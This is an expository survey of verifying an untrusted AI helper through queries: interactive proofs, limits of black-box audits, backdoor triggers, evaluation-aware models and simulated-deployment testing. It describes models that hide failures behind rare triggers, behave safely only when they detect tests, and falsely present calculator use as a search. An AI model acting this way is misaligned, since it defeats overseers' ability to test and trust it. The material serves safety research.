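# Verifying that a helper's answers are trustworthy when an observer can only query it

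## The question, the two parties and what the observer can see

An observer with limited time, data or computing power puts questions to a more capable but untrusted helper, sees only the answers, and has to decide whether to believe them. This problem arises in theoretical computer science, statistics and AI safety. In 1985 László Babai and, separately, Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff gave it its best-known mathematical form, the interactive proof, a conversation in which a powerful but untrusted party convinces a weak one that a claim is true. Learning theorists, auditors of AI systems and economists who study forecasters have since worked on closely related problems under other names. The helper may be called an oracle, a server, a prover, a program, an expert or "Alice", and the observer a verifier, a user, a tester, an auditor or "Bob".

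*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) starts with a student, Bob, who cannot solve an algebra question. He asks a language model that he knows scores 90% on algebra benchmarks, and it answers 42. Should he believe that 42 is the answer to his question? Asking the model for an explanation is of limited help, because it can argue persuasively for a wrong answer and poorly for a right one.

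The question is x, the correct answer is f(x), and the helper's answer is H(x). The observer can ask at most T questions, has limited computing time, and finishes with a verdict of accept or reject. It cannot look up f(x), because then it would not need a helper. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) applies this set-up to a person reviewing a language model's claim. In that paper, T stands for the reviewer's attention and fatigue, and a reviewer who runs out of questions rejects the claim.

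### Right about what?

People often confuse three things that Bob might want to know. The first is whether a particular answer is right, meaning that H(x) equals f(x) for the question x he asked. The second is whether the model is right on most questions drawn from some distribution μ, such as the mix of problems in a benchmark. Amit and colleagues call a model α-correct if it answers a question drawn from μ correctly with probability at least α, and a benchmark score estimates α. The third is whether the model will be right on the questions that matter later, in the exam or in a job, which come from another distribution that he may be unable to sample.

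The 90% score settles only the middle one. A model can score 90% by getting the same tenth of all questions wrong every time. If Bob's question is in that tenth, the model will answer it wrong despite its score, and if all the questions on his exam are, he will fail the exam.

The gap between testing and later use can be much wider than that. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain very little snow. Suppose it snows on one test drive in a thousand and the car fails on exactly those drives. The measured failure rate is 0.1%, but the car would fail on 90% of trips for an owner who drives in snow nine times out of ten.

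A reliable procedure for checking single answers also gives a lower bound on a model's average accuracy. Suppose the model convinces the procedure on a fraction β of the questions drawn from μ, and the procedure accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s. Amit and colleagues show that the model then answers at least a fraction β − s of them correctly. With β = 0.95 and s = 0.01, that is 94%. High average accuracy, however, doesn't establish that any particular answer is right. The per-answer guarantee against wrong answers also still holds if the distribution of questions changes, because it doesn't depend on μ, but the observer has to keep checking.

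### Incapable, biased and deceptive helpers

An incapable helper cannot find f(x). A biased helper errs in a consistent direction, perhaps in good faith, like a specialist who recommends surgery more often than the evidence supports. A deceptive helper could give f(x) but gives a different answer to make the observer believe it. The three helpers give wrong answers for different reasons, but the observer sees only the answers.

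The standard measure of how well a test tells two helpers apart is its distinguishing advantage, which is how much more often it returns "reliable" for one than for the other. If a test returns "reliable" 90% of the time for a good helper and 85% of the time for a bad one, its advantage is 0.05. If two helpers give the same answers to every question, any test that only queries them has an advantage of zero, even if the helpers work differently inside.

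In Srivastava's definitions, the model has a hidden yes-or-no variable that is rarely "yes" in testing and often "yes" in use, and its outputs look safe except when the variable is "yes". The definitions don't mention motive, so they cover both a model that detects tests and behaves well during them and the car in the snow, which is merely incompetent. An input that sets off the bad behaviour is called a trigger input. If trigger inputs are rare enough, a modest number of questions will miss them.

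If Bob has a check that catches wrong answers whatever their cause, he doesn't need to know whether the helper is incapable or deceptive. The cause matters a good deal, though, for predicting the helper's later behaviour. An incapable helper tends to make mistakes on hard problems, and an observer can often guess which problems those are. A deceptive helper has an incentive to put its wrong answers where nobody is likely to check.

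### Levels of access

What the observer can find out also depends on what it may look at. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, imagine a medical board auditing a program that estimates patients' chances of surviving five years. The board receives patient files, with outcomes that are either real or drawn at random according to the program's predictions, and tries to tell which. They distinguish four levels of access:

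1. The board sees only the files and outcomes.
2. It also sees the program's prediction for each patient in the files.
3. It can put any patient it likes to the program, including invented ones who differ from a real patient in one detail.
4. It can read the program's code.

Level 3 is query access, which people usually have when they use an AI model through a chat window. Choosing questions is a large step up from being given samples. At level 2, a program of size of order s/ε² can fool every test of size s, up to a distinguishing advantage of ε. At level 3, Dwork and colleagues can still build such a program, but its size grows like s times q to a power of order 1/ε², where q is the number of questions a test may ask. They also show that much of this growth is unavoidable if a well-studied counting problem on graphs is as hard as it looks, because a board with query access can use the program's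 answers to easier problems to check its answers to harder ones. They conclude that auditors of the risk scores used in courts should have at least query access.

Even at level 4, where the observer has the program's code, large errors can go undetected. Suppose that each patient's fate is fully determined, that half survive, and that no feasible computation can tell which half. A program that predicts a 50% chance of survival for everyone then passes every feasible test, even though each prediction is off by 50 percentage points.

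Writers on AI auditing use a different vocabulary for access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses "black-box" for query access and "white-box" for full access to a network's weights, activations and gradients, including the ability to train it further. It uses "outside-the-box" for access to documentation, training data and the developer's own test results. "Grey-box" has different meanings in different papers. In the 2024 paper it means a partial view of the inside, such as some neuron activations or the probabilities behind each output. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) it means access to the logs, prompts and tool records of a deployed system, without the weights, which an auditor could easily have without the partial view of the inside, or vice versa.

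Sources disagree about how much query access is worth. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends it as the minimum any audit needs, because it yields evidence about the actual system and because questioning a model thousands of times is far easier than running the same experiment on a company's hiring managers. The paper also describes the results as "guaranteed to be faithful" to behaviour in practice, which seems too strong. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer who knows the tests can adjust the outputs on the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw. An observed answer is good evidence about that question, asked in that setting, but weaker evidence about questions nobody asked.

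If two models give the same answers to every question an observer can feasibly ask, the observer has to look inside them for any difference. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside trained networks. Casper and colleagues argue that interpretability tools can give stronger assurance about what a system knows, and that questioning alone is unreliable for finding backdoors, which are planted trigger inputs.

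If the observer can look inside the model, the difficulty becomes how far to trust the instrument. Srivastava considers a probe, a function that uses the model's internals to predict whether an input is a trigger. Suppose it flags 90% of triggers and wrongly flags 10% of ordinary inputs. If it flags 26% of all inputs, the corrected estimate of the share of triggers is (0.26 − 0.10) / 0.80, or 20%. If the probe is right only 60% of the time on both triggers and ordinary inputs, the divisor falls from 0.80 to 0.20, and reaching the same precision can take 16 times as many inputs. The observer also has to know the probe's error rates and needs inputs from the later setting to run it on.

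### Fixed and adaptive helpers

A fixed helper, such as a pocket calculator, gives answers that never depend on earlier questions. An adaptive helper may base each answer on the whole conversation so far, as a witness does under cross-examination and a chatbot can within a session. This difference is crucial in the many tests that compare answers to related questions, because an adaptive helper can make its later answers fit an earlier lie.

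Srivastava treats the model as fixed, while Amit and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues allow it to adapt. An observer who can wipe the session before every question has in effect made the helper fixed, provided nothing carries over between sessions. (Srivastava's "adaptive evaluator" is something else: an observer who picks each question after seeing the earlier answers.)

### Completeness and soundness

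A checking procedure can wrongly reject a good answer or accept a bad one. Completeness limits the first error, and soundness limits the second. In Amit and colleagues' version, completeness requires an honest helper with which the observer accepts f(x) with certainty for every x. Soundness requires that for every x, every wrong answer and every helper, however powerful, the observer accepts with probability at most s, the soundness error. A useful procedure needs both properties, since accepting everything would satisfy completeness and rejecting everything would satisfy soundness.

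Zhang and colleagues illustrate soundness with an organiser checking a language model's claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The claim breaks into J separate requirements, such as that Lee's keynote and panel do not overlap. The organiser checks one at random against the records. If the schedule has a conflict, this check catches it with probability at least 1/J, whatever the model outputs.

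That guarantee is weak. With 20 requirements and one conflict, the organiser needs 59 random draws to push the chance of missing it below 5%, but could read the whole list in 20. Spot checks are useful when a false claim produces errors in many places. If a tenth of the requirements fail, 29 draws are enough, whether the list has 200 entries or 20,000. Much of the skill in designing interactive proofs is restating a claim so that any error in it shows up in many places.

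Zhang and colleagues also account for mistakes people make while checking. Suppose a correctly done check catches a false claim half the time, and the reviewer does nine checks in ten correctly. A false claim then passes each check with probability at most 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. Under their rule, the reviewer rejects the claim at the first failed check and accepts it once enough checks have passed. In this example, six passes bring the risk of accepting a false claim below 5%, even if the helper is adaptive and the rounds are not independent.

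But a true claim must pass the same six checks. If the model gives an adequate response 98% of the time, the guaranteed chance of acceptance is (0.98 × 0.9)⁶, or about 47%. With an error-free reviewer, five checks would be enough, and the guaranteed chance would be about 90%. So the observer's reliability matters a great deal, and adding more checks lowers completeness.

### What a bounded observer can check

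Theorists usually model a bounded observer as an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, which means its running time stays below a fixed power of the input's length. Adding up the length of a delivery route with n stops is possible in polynomial time because it takes about n additions. Comparing every possible round trip takes longer than polynomial time because the number of trips grows too quickly with the number of stops, reaching about 61 quadrillion at 20 stops.

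NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have a short certificate that a polynomial-time observer can check. MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021) gives the example of Sudoku, where a completed grid is easy to check however long it took to fill in. The certificate proves only "yes" answers. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden that Keld Helsgaun found in March 2003. Anybody with the map data could add up its length, but showing that no shorter trip existed took another 14 months and the equivalent of about 85 years of computing on a single machine. The P versus NP question, which is still open, asks whether every problem in NP can also be solved in polynomial time.

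PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. An example is deciding whether the first player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size. A program can decide this by working through one line of play after another, remembering only the current one. Nobody knows of a short certificate for such a win in general. But a conversation can replace the certificate, because Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that the problems with interactive proofs are exactly those in PSPACE. So a polynomial-time observer who can ask questions, and choose them at random, can check claims far beyond what it could work out alone.

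### Repeating an unreliable test

Definitions in this area often allow a test to err one time in three, but repeating the test and taking the majority verdict makes errors less likely. Three runs reduce the chance of error from 33% to 26%, five reduce it to 21%, and eleven to 12%. The chance of error keeps shrinking exponentially with more runs.

BYU's course handout *Probabilistic Turing Machines* has a short proof that repeating a test and taking the majority answer reduces the error. Suppose the test errs with probability ε, below one half, and is run 2k times. The majority is wrong only if at least k runs are wrong, counting a tie as a failure. Each such sequence of results has probability at most (ε(1 − ε))ᵏ, and there are at most 4ᵏ of them, so the overall error is at most (4ε(1 − ε))ᵏ. For ε = 1/3 that is (8/9)ᵏ, and 118 runs bring it below one in a thousand. For ε = 0.3, 80 runs are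 enough. Lecture notes from the University of Washington (2024) prove that a much smaller edge over a coin flip is also enough, with more runs, as long as the edge shrinks no faster than one over a fixed power of the input's length.

The proof requires the runs to be independent and the test to be right more than half the time on the specific input being tested. In notes from Purdue University, the probability is over the algorithm's own random choices, with the input held fixed. Bob's 90%, however, is an average over questions. If his question belongs to the tenth that the model always gets wrong, he can ask it 118 times and get the same wrong answer, 42, every time.

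## Why questions alone cannot rule out rare or concealed wrong answers

Suppose two helpers give the same answer to 9,999 questions in every 10,000, and on the remaining one, one helper is right and the other is wrong. An observer with access to only one of them cannot tell from the answers which one it has until it asks a question on which they differ.

Let ε be the share of such questions, here 0.0001, and suppose the observer asks m questions drawn independently at random. The probability that all of them miss the difference is (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). Asking at least ln(1/η)/ε questions therefore keeps this probability at or below η. For η = 5%, this formula gives 29,958 questions, and the exact minimum is 29,956. After 1,000 questions, the chance of having found the difference is about 9.5%, so no test that uses 1,000 random questions can have a distinguishing advantage above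 about 0.095.

If an observer checks m answers and finds no failures, they can rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 3/m (the 3 approximates ln 20). In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) sampled about 100,000 replies from each language model they studied, which gave them a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure if the failure rate was roughly 0.003%. At that rate, a model that handles a billion queries a day would fail 30,000 times a day.

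The calculation also assumes that the observer recognises every wrong answer it receives. If it recognises each one only with probability c, cε replaces ε in the calculation. An observer that spots half of the wrong answers therefore needs about 60,000 questions instead of 30,000.

### Failures that give some warning

An observer can do better than 3/m if queries vary in how likely they are to produce bad behaviour. A language model can answer the same query differently each time, so Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate each query's elicitation probability p, the chance that a single reply shows the bad behaviour. A query that looks harmless after one reply may have p = 0.001, which gives the observer a measure of risk before any bad reply appears.

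They convert p into a score, −log(−log p), and track the highest score as the number of queries n grows. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that the highest scores should grow roughly linearly with log n. So they fit a line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extend it. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value.

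Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the probability of rare events by reaching them in stages rather than by extrapolating. They generate random prompts, score each reply for severity (its length, for instance), and keep the prompts with the worst few replies. They then generate variations on those prompts whose replies are at least as severe, and repeat the process. If each round keeps the worst tenth, four rounds reach events with a probability of one in 10,000. The method needed only query access and as few as 200 replies. But its probabilities apply to the artificial prompts it generates, and Eshra and colleagues warn against treating them as failure rates in real use.

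Neither method helps much against a helper that behaves perfectly until it meets a trigger input. Every other query has an elicitation probability of zero, and every other reply has the same severity, so there is no gradient to follow or trend to extrapolate. Jones and colleagues also assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, which may well be false when a trigger is concealed.

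An observer with access to the model's internals can estimate a small probability well from fewer samples. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) alter a model's internal activations to create an unsafe version that produces harmful replies more often. They sample from this version and reweight each reply by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. The resulting estimate applies only to a given query, so the observer still has to know which queries to try.

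### When triggers are rare in testing and common in use

A failure on one question in 10,000 may be tolerable if the same rate holds later. The self-driving car that fails in snow is dangerous because its owner drives in snow far more often than its testers did. Srivastava works out how badly an observer can misjudge a model in this situation, using these quantities:

- ε is the largest share of test inputs that are triggers, and δ is the smallest share of inputs in later use that are.
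- ℓ₀ and ℓ₁ are the model's average losses on ordinary inputs and on triggers, on a scale from 0 to 1, and L is the difference between them.
- m is the number of questions.
- R is the model's average loss in later use, which the observer has to estimate.

Suppose a safe model has no triggers and has R = ℓ₀, while an unsafe model gives the same answers except on triggers and has R of at least ℓ₀ + δL. If the observer asks m random test questions, the probability that none is a trigger is at least (1 − ε)ᵐ, and in that case both models give the same answers.

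Suppose a fair coin decides which model the observer gets. An estimate is off by at least δL/2 if it falls on the opposite side of the midpoint between the two values of R from the true value. When the answers contain no clue, this happens half the time. The average error is therefore at least (1 − ε)ᵐ × ½ × δL/2 = (δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ, and the observer's error on at least one of the two models must be as large as this average.

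With ε = 0.0001, m = 1,000, δ = 0.5 and L = 1, the bound is about 0.113, a serious error when the true losses differ by 0.5. The 4 in the formula can be replaced by a 2, because the errors of any single estimate on the two models add up to at least δL. This raises the observer's minimum average error to about 0.226. An observer who asked nothing and always guessed the midpoint would be off by 0.25, so a thousand random questions reduce the error by at most about 0.024.

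### Choosing the questions

An observer can choose its questions instead of asking at random, following up suspicious answers and testing cases where wrong answers seem likely. Srivastava also gives a bound for this observer, (εL/4)(1 − mε). With the same numbers, it is 0.0000225, about 5,000 times smaller than 0.113.

In the proof, the triggers are scattered over all possible inputs as if at random, so each new question hits one with probability ε, whatever the observer has learned so far. Over m questions, the chance of any hit is at most mε, here 10%. In the other cases, at least 90%, the safe and unsafe models give identical answers, so the observer cannot tell them apart however cleverly the questions were chosen.

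But triggers scattered like this are as rare in later use as in testing. (The argument holds only if later use is spread over far more inputs than the observer can ask about.) The unsafe model's average loss in use is then only εL, or 0.0001, higher than the safe one's. An observer who assumed there were no triggers would, on average, be off by that much. So the bound is correct but weak. It shows that a clever questioner can't find evenly scattered triggers efficiently, but it doesn't show whether a clever questioner can miss a large danger.

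The danger is large only if something steers later use towards the triggers and keeps the observer away from them. Srivastava gets this from the cryptographic assumption that trapdoor one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse without a secret. Under this assumption, there are models for which every input in later use is a trigger, so δ = 1. No polynomial-time observer who lacks the secret can tell these models from safe ones with more than a negligible advantage, meaning one that is smaller than one over any fixed power of the secret's length once the secret is long enough.

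Most cryptographers expect that trapdoor one-way functions exist, but nobody has proved it, and a proof would settle P versus NP. A more practical restriction is that the observer must be unable to compute the function itself. If it could, it would be able to produce triggers at will, and the result would no longer hold. The theorem also describes a worst case, in which someone or something holds the secret and sends triggers to the model in use. Srivastava says the bounds do not imply that ordinary trained models behave like this.

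### What a look inside adds, and what samples from later use add

Srivastava contrasts these limits with a positive result for an observer who can look inside the model with a probe. The probe's quality is γ, the share of triggers it flags plus the share of ordinary inputs it passes, minus 1. A probe that is right 90% of the time on both has γ = 0.8. Under the bound, estimating R to within ε_R with probability at least 1 − η takes 18/(γ²ε_R²) · log(12/η) inputs from later use and the same number of test inputs. With γ = 0.8 and ε_R = η = 0.05, that is about 61,700 of each.

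The share of triggers in testing, ε, does not appear in this formula, but that does not show that access to the internals has removed the problem of rare triggers. The observer has also received inputs from later use, which the observers in the earlier theorems did not have. If it can score the model's answers to those inputs, it can average the scores without using the probe. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample average strays from the true average, ln(2/η)/(2ε_R²) inputs are enough, which is 738 here.

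So most of the improvement comes from the samples. A probe could still help an observer who has inputs from later use but can't tell good answers from bad, as people who need a helper usually can't. But the direct way to measure the probe's error rates is to run it on known triggers, and an observer who already has a representative collection of triggers has found the bad behaviour without the probe.

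The bound also has a gap. It relies on a correction that is meant to recover ℓ₁, the average loss on triggers, from the losses on inputs that the probe did and didn't flag. If the probe is right 90% of the time, a tenth of inputs are triggers, and the loss is 1 on triggers and 0 elsewhere, the printed correction gives about 0.56 for ℓ₁, when the true value is 1. The proof also treats each average as if it were taken over all the test inputs. If triggers make up one test input in 10,000, a set of 61,700 contains about six, too few to measure the loss on triggers to within a few percentage points.

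### Helpers that react to being tested

In the argument so far, a trigger is a property of the question. A language model also receives context with the question, including the instructions before it and the required answer format, so it may answer the same question differently in a test than in actual use.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, calls a model evaluation-aware if its answers depend on a signal that carries any information about whether it is being tested. Like Srivastava's definitions, this one covers both accidental and deliberate differences in behaviour.

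Two models are behaviourally equivalent under a test if every possible record of the test is equally likely with either of them. Santos-Grueiro's theorem gives conditions under which a test leaves the observer with such a pair:

1. The test covers only some of the conversations that the model could have.
2. The models that the observer has to consider include some whose answers depend on the signal.
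3. Two of the models agree on every conversation the test can reach and differ on others.

The test therefore can't identify which of those two models the observer has, however it scores the results. Statisticians call this non-identifiability. This follows because the probability of a test record is the product of the probabilities of the observer's questions and the model's answers, averaged over the signal. The questions come from the same procedure in both cases, and the answers have the same probabilities by condition 3, so each test record is equally likely with either model.

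The proof relies almost entirely on condition 3 and never uses condition 2. A model that fails only on untested inputs satisfies the theorem without reacting to tests. Evaluation awareness matters because it makes such pairs harder to eliminate. Testers can add snow to expose a car that fails only in snow, but an observer can ask a model that reacts to signs of testing the same question that will matter later and still get a good answer.

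Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with simulated agents that cross a grid containing lava. The bridge across the lava always has visible guardrails in testing, but only half the time in later use. One agent always takes the safe path. The second takes it when it sees guardrails and otherwise takes a risky shortcut. Over 100,000 test runs each, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In later use, the rates were 0.024% and 48.4%. The agents' rules guarantee this gap, so the figures don't show how common the problem is in real models. Santos-Grueiro does not claim that testing is useless, or that a model that passes must be deceptive.

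### Which condition can an observer break?

An observer can do little about condition 1, because there are far too many possible conversations to test. But it may be able to weaken the signal by making tests look like ordinary use.

Santos-Grueiro gives a formula for how much disguising a test helps. Let I be the mutual information between what the model sees and whether it is in a test or in use, which measures how much one reveals about the other. If the two settings are equally likely, the probability of any given kind of answer can differ between them by at most √(2I). In natural units, I is about 0.69 when the model can always tell the settings apart. With I = 0.005, the difference is at most 0.1. To lower that limit to 0.0001, the observer has to reduce I to five billionths. Limiting rare failures therefore requires a much better disguise than limiting large differences in behaviour.

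The most direct way to disguise a test is to build it from real questions. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took users' conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, cut each conversation off after a user message, and had a new model write the next reply. Then they used GPT-5.2, one of the company's models, to classify whether each conversation was a test. It classified 5.12% of the simulated conversations and 5.38% of the real ones as tests, compared with between 98.9% and 100% for the traditional tests they tried, which included coding and mathematics benchmarks.

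Nearly equal rates are encouraging, but they don't prove that the signal has gone. GPT-5.2 was looking for tests in general, and a model might tell simulated conversations from real ones by some detail that doesn't make them look like tests. Williams and colleagues checked this more directly on coding sessions, where the model uses tools and another model has to fake the tools' responses. They showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated ending to the same session and asked it to pick the real one. With a basic simulator, GPT-5.4 picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. When the simulator also had the original conversation, the code and records of past tool responses, the figure rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, so GPT-5.4's distinguishing advantage was close to zero. A helper with a concealed trigger might still rely on something that GPT-5.4 didn't consider.

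The forecasts were useful but uneven. The simulation predicted the direction of change for 12 of the 13 kinds of misbehaviour that could be compared and whose rate changed by at least half between models. A set of deliberately difficult prompts correctly predicted 7. For the release of GPT-5.4, however, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that nothing would change. Its worst forecast was for how often the model would use the browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the true rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments.

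Outside observers rarely have access to private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, and 95% of the predicted rates were within about a factor of eleven of the real ones. For failures involving tool use and long tasks, which rarely appear in WildChat, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. Estimates based on a stand-in for later use are less reliable the less it resembles that use. In Srivastava's framework, if the probability the stand-in gives to any set of inputs is wrong by at most τ, the estimated loss can be off by a further τL.

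Even a perfect simulation can miss rare failures, because it samples a limited number of conversations. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations, which a simulation of 1 million is unlikely to contain. The chance of seeing it is 9.5%.

### Catching the failure when it comes up

An observer who can't find a rare failure in advance may still be able to catch it when it matters, because the observer then only needs to decide whether to trust the answer to one specific question.

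*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this as a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker picks a yes-or-no function f from some class. A trigger input x\* is then chosen at random, and the attacker replaces f with another function from the class that gives the opposite answer on x\* but agrees with f on all but a small share ε of inputs. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and must tell which. It can read the function's full description, so it has more than query access. The researchers chose this form of the game because, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a model can contain hidden behaviour that no feasible inspection of the model alone will reveal.

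The defender has a chance because the trigger is random. If the attacker knew the trigger before choosing the original function, it could start with a function that already behaved oddly at that point and "alter" it by removing the oddity. The defender would then be unable to tell the two cases apart.

A defender with unlimited computing power can learn from random examples what the function should answer on the input in question, and compare this with its actual answer. The defender uses samples small enough to avoid most of the altered inputs, repeats the process and takes a majority vote. Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender's chance of success approaches 1 exactly when ε shrinks faster than 1 over the class's VC dimension. The VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class is, is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible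 pattern of answers. But under certain cryptographic assumptions, no polynomial-time defender succeeds for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, which includes nearly anything a computer can evaluate quickly.

### Help from an AI that the observer does not trust

A related theorem gives a polynomial-time observer two extra resources and gets past this obstacle. The observer can consult a trusted source for a while, and it can talk throughout to a very powerful AI that it doesn't trust. One could think of the trusted source as a careful human expert whose time is expensive, and of the AI as offering a cheap program that supposedly gives the same answers. The game goes as follows:

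1. Nature chooses a trusted function g from a known class G of yes-or-no functions on n-bit inputs. It also draws a failure point x\* uniformly at random from all 2ⁿ inputs. The observer knows neither.
2. The AI, which has unlimited computing power, hands over a function f from G.
3. The observer has n³ steps for testing. It can ask for g's answer on any input, read the full description of f, and talk to the AI.
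4. Access to g ends, and the observer commits itself to a flagging procedure. For each new input, this procedure can use f, the observer's notes and further conversation with the AI, and it must either flag the input or let it pass.

If f and g are the same function and the AI has been honest throughout, the procedure may flag at most 1% of inputs. If f and g differ at x\*, it must flag x\*. The theorem states that, for every class G whose functions have descriptions of n² bits and run in polynomial time, a polynomial-time observer can win this game with probability above 98% once n is large enough. Any other fixed power of n can replace n², so the theorem covers circuits of polynomial size.

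The proof uses the sampling bound from the beginning of this section, this time to help the observer. The observer asks for g's answers on n³ random inputs. Let B be the set of all functions in G that match all of those answers. A function that differs from g on at least 1/n of all inputs is in B with probability at most (1 − 1/n)^(n³), which is at most e^(−n²). There are at most 2^(n²) functions in G, so the probability that B contains any such function is at most (2/e)^(n²), which is tiny. So almost certainly, every function in B differs from g on less than 1/n of inputs.

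At the random point x\*, on average less than 1/n of the functions in B disagree with g. By Markov's inequality (at most a tenth of people can have ten times the average income or more), the chance that more than 1% of them disagree is below 100/n, which is 1% when n is 10,000. So if f is wrong at x\*, almost no functions in B agree with it there. If f equals g, then on at least 99% of inputs, at least 99% of B agrees with it. The observer only has to distinguish these two cases, and it flags the input unless the AI proves that nearly all of B agrees with f there.

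The observer can't count the functions in B itself, because there may be exponentially many. The AI can, and it can prove its count. Counting B takes a polynomial amount of memory, since a program can go through the descriptions one at a time, so by Shamir's theorem there is an interactive proof of the result. For each later input, the AI uses a shorter protocol, due to Goldwasser and Michael Sipser, for proving that a set is large. If the AI lies, the proof fails with high probability and the observer flags the input. (Strictly, checking the proofs takes more than n³ steps, but still polynomial time.)

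The observer never has to find x\* in advance, which would be hopeless among 2ⁿ inputs. Although the rules give the observer a description of f, the procedure needs only f's answer on the input in question, so query access to f would be enough. The observer does need the period of access to g. An observer in Srivastava's setting can't form the set B at all, because it has no trusted answers and no limit on what the model might be.

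The guarantee requires the AI to search through as many as 2^(n²) functions, a number with about 30 million digits when n = 10,000. No physical computer could do this, so a practical version would need a way to avoid such computations. The AI also has to keep supplying proofs for as long as the system is in use, although the observer can send its random choices in advance so that each input needs only one message back. The theorem covers only a single failure point, though extending it to several may be easy. The observer must also know a class that contains g. A complete account of what people want from an AI may be too complicated for that, but a lower standard, such as avoiding catastrophic actions, might have a short enough description.

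The assumption that the failure point is random is the hardest to defend. A class can contain many functions that agree with g everywhere except at one particular input, and the observer's sample will almost certainly miss that input. The functions left in B may then be evenly split there, so the observer can't infer g's value from them. Such a split is very unlikely at a randomly drawn point, but a deceptive AI that could choose where to fail would choose a point where it occurs.

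## What it means for a helper to be helpful

A helper may be able to work out every answer and still be useless to an observer. *Towards Universal Semantic Communication* (Juba and Sudan, 2007) gives an extreme example. Each time the observer asks a yes-or-no question, the helper secretly tosses a coin. It gives the right answer if the coin lands heads and the opposite answer if it lands tails.

Each reply is then "yes" half the time, whatever the truth, so the observer learns nothing from it. But someone who could see the helper's coin would get the right answer every time. A helper that tossed its coin only once, at the start of the conversation, would be far more useful, because the observer could first ask a question whose answer it already knew, see whether the reply was reversed, and correct all later replies accordingly.

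Juba and Sudan call a helper L-helpful if some polynomial-time observer can use it to decide L after any history of messages. Deciding L means that, for every question x, the observer's verdict equals L(x) with probability at least 2/3. The definition requires only that one such observer exists, and that observer may have the helper's private code built in. An L-helpful helper can therefore still be useless to the observer who is asking.

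It matters that the same observer has to succeed after every history. Suppose the helper with the coin had made all its tosses in advance and listed the results. After any given history, either an observer that believes the next reply or one that reverses it would succeed. But neither would succeed after every history, so this helper isn't L-helpful.

The definition also excludes a helper that answers well until it receives one garbled message and then permanently stops cooperating. This restriction matters because an observer that doesn't know the helper's language will send many garbled messages before it gets one right. An observer that can reset the session avoids the problem, since it only needs the helper to be helpful from a fresh start.

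### An observer that works with every helpful helper

An observer is universal for L if it is complete and sound. Completeness means that with any L-helpful helper, the observer decides L in expected polynomial time, where the polynomial may depend on the helper. Soundness means that with any helper, helpful or not, the observer answers any given question wrongly with probability at most 1/3.

Juba and Sudan prove that a universal observer exists for every PSPACE-complete problem. A problem is PSPACE-complete if it is in PSPACE and every other problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time translation into it. Deciding who can win from a Hex position is PSPACE-complete, so a perfect Hex player could answer any PSPACE question that an observer translated into a Hex position.

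The observer's difficulty is that it doesn't know how to talk to the helper. It therefore goes through all possible interpreters, which are programs that turn a question into messages and the replies into a "yes" or "no". For each interpreter, each time limit and each candidate answer b, it does the following:

1. It starts an interactive proof of the claim that L(x) = b and plays the part of the checker itself.
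2. Whenever the proof calls for a reply from the prover, it translates "what is the best reply here?" into a question about L. This is possible because working out the best reply takes only polynomial memory.
3. It puts that question to the helper through the interpreter and uses the result as the prover's reply.
4. It repeats the proof many times. If most runs succeed, it gives b as its verdict, and otherwise it moves on to the next combination.

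An L-helpful helper serves as an honest prover if the observer has the right interpreter and enough time, so the proof of a true claim succeeds. If the interpreter is wrong, the replies may be meaningless or misleading, but because interactive proofs are sound, the observer will rarely accept a false claim, whether it results from a misunderstanding or a lie.

The repetition in step 4 is necessary because the observer may try many interpreters. If each had a one-in-three chance of accepting a false claim, a thousand of them would almost certainly produce a wrong verdict. By the bound on majority votes given earlier, running each proof 236 times brings that chance below one in a million, so the chance that any of a thousand interpreters produces a wrong verdict is at most one in a thousand. In parallel, the observer searches for the answer by itself. This search takes exponential time, but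 it guarantees that the observer eventually finishes even if the helper is silent, and it limits how many interpreters a dishonest helper can exploit. An unhelpful helper can therefore waste a lot of the observer's time but will rarely mislead it.

### Nothing outside PSPACE

Juba and Sudan prove that no observer can verify helpers' answers to a problem outside PSPACE if the class of helpers it might meet is semantically closed, even if every helper in the class is L-helpful. A class is semantically closed if, for each helper in it, the class also contains every helper that behaves the same way in a different code, as long as translating in both directions takes polynomial time. A helper that uses a different code may respond in any way to messages that aren't in that code.

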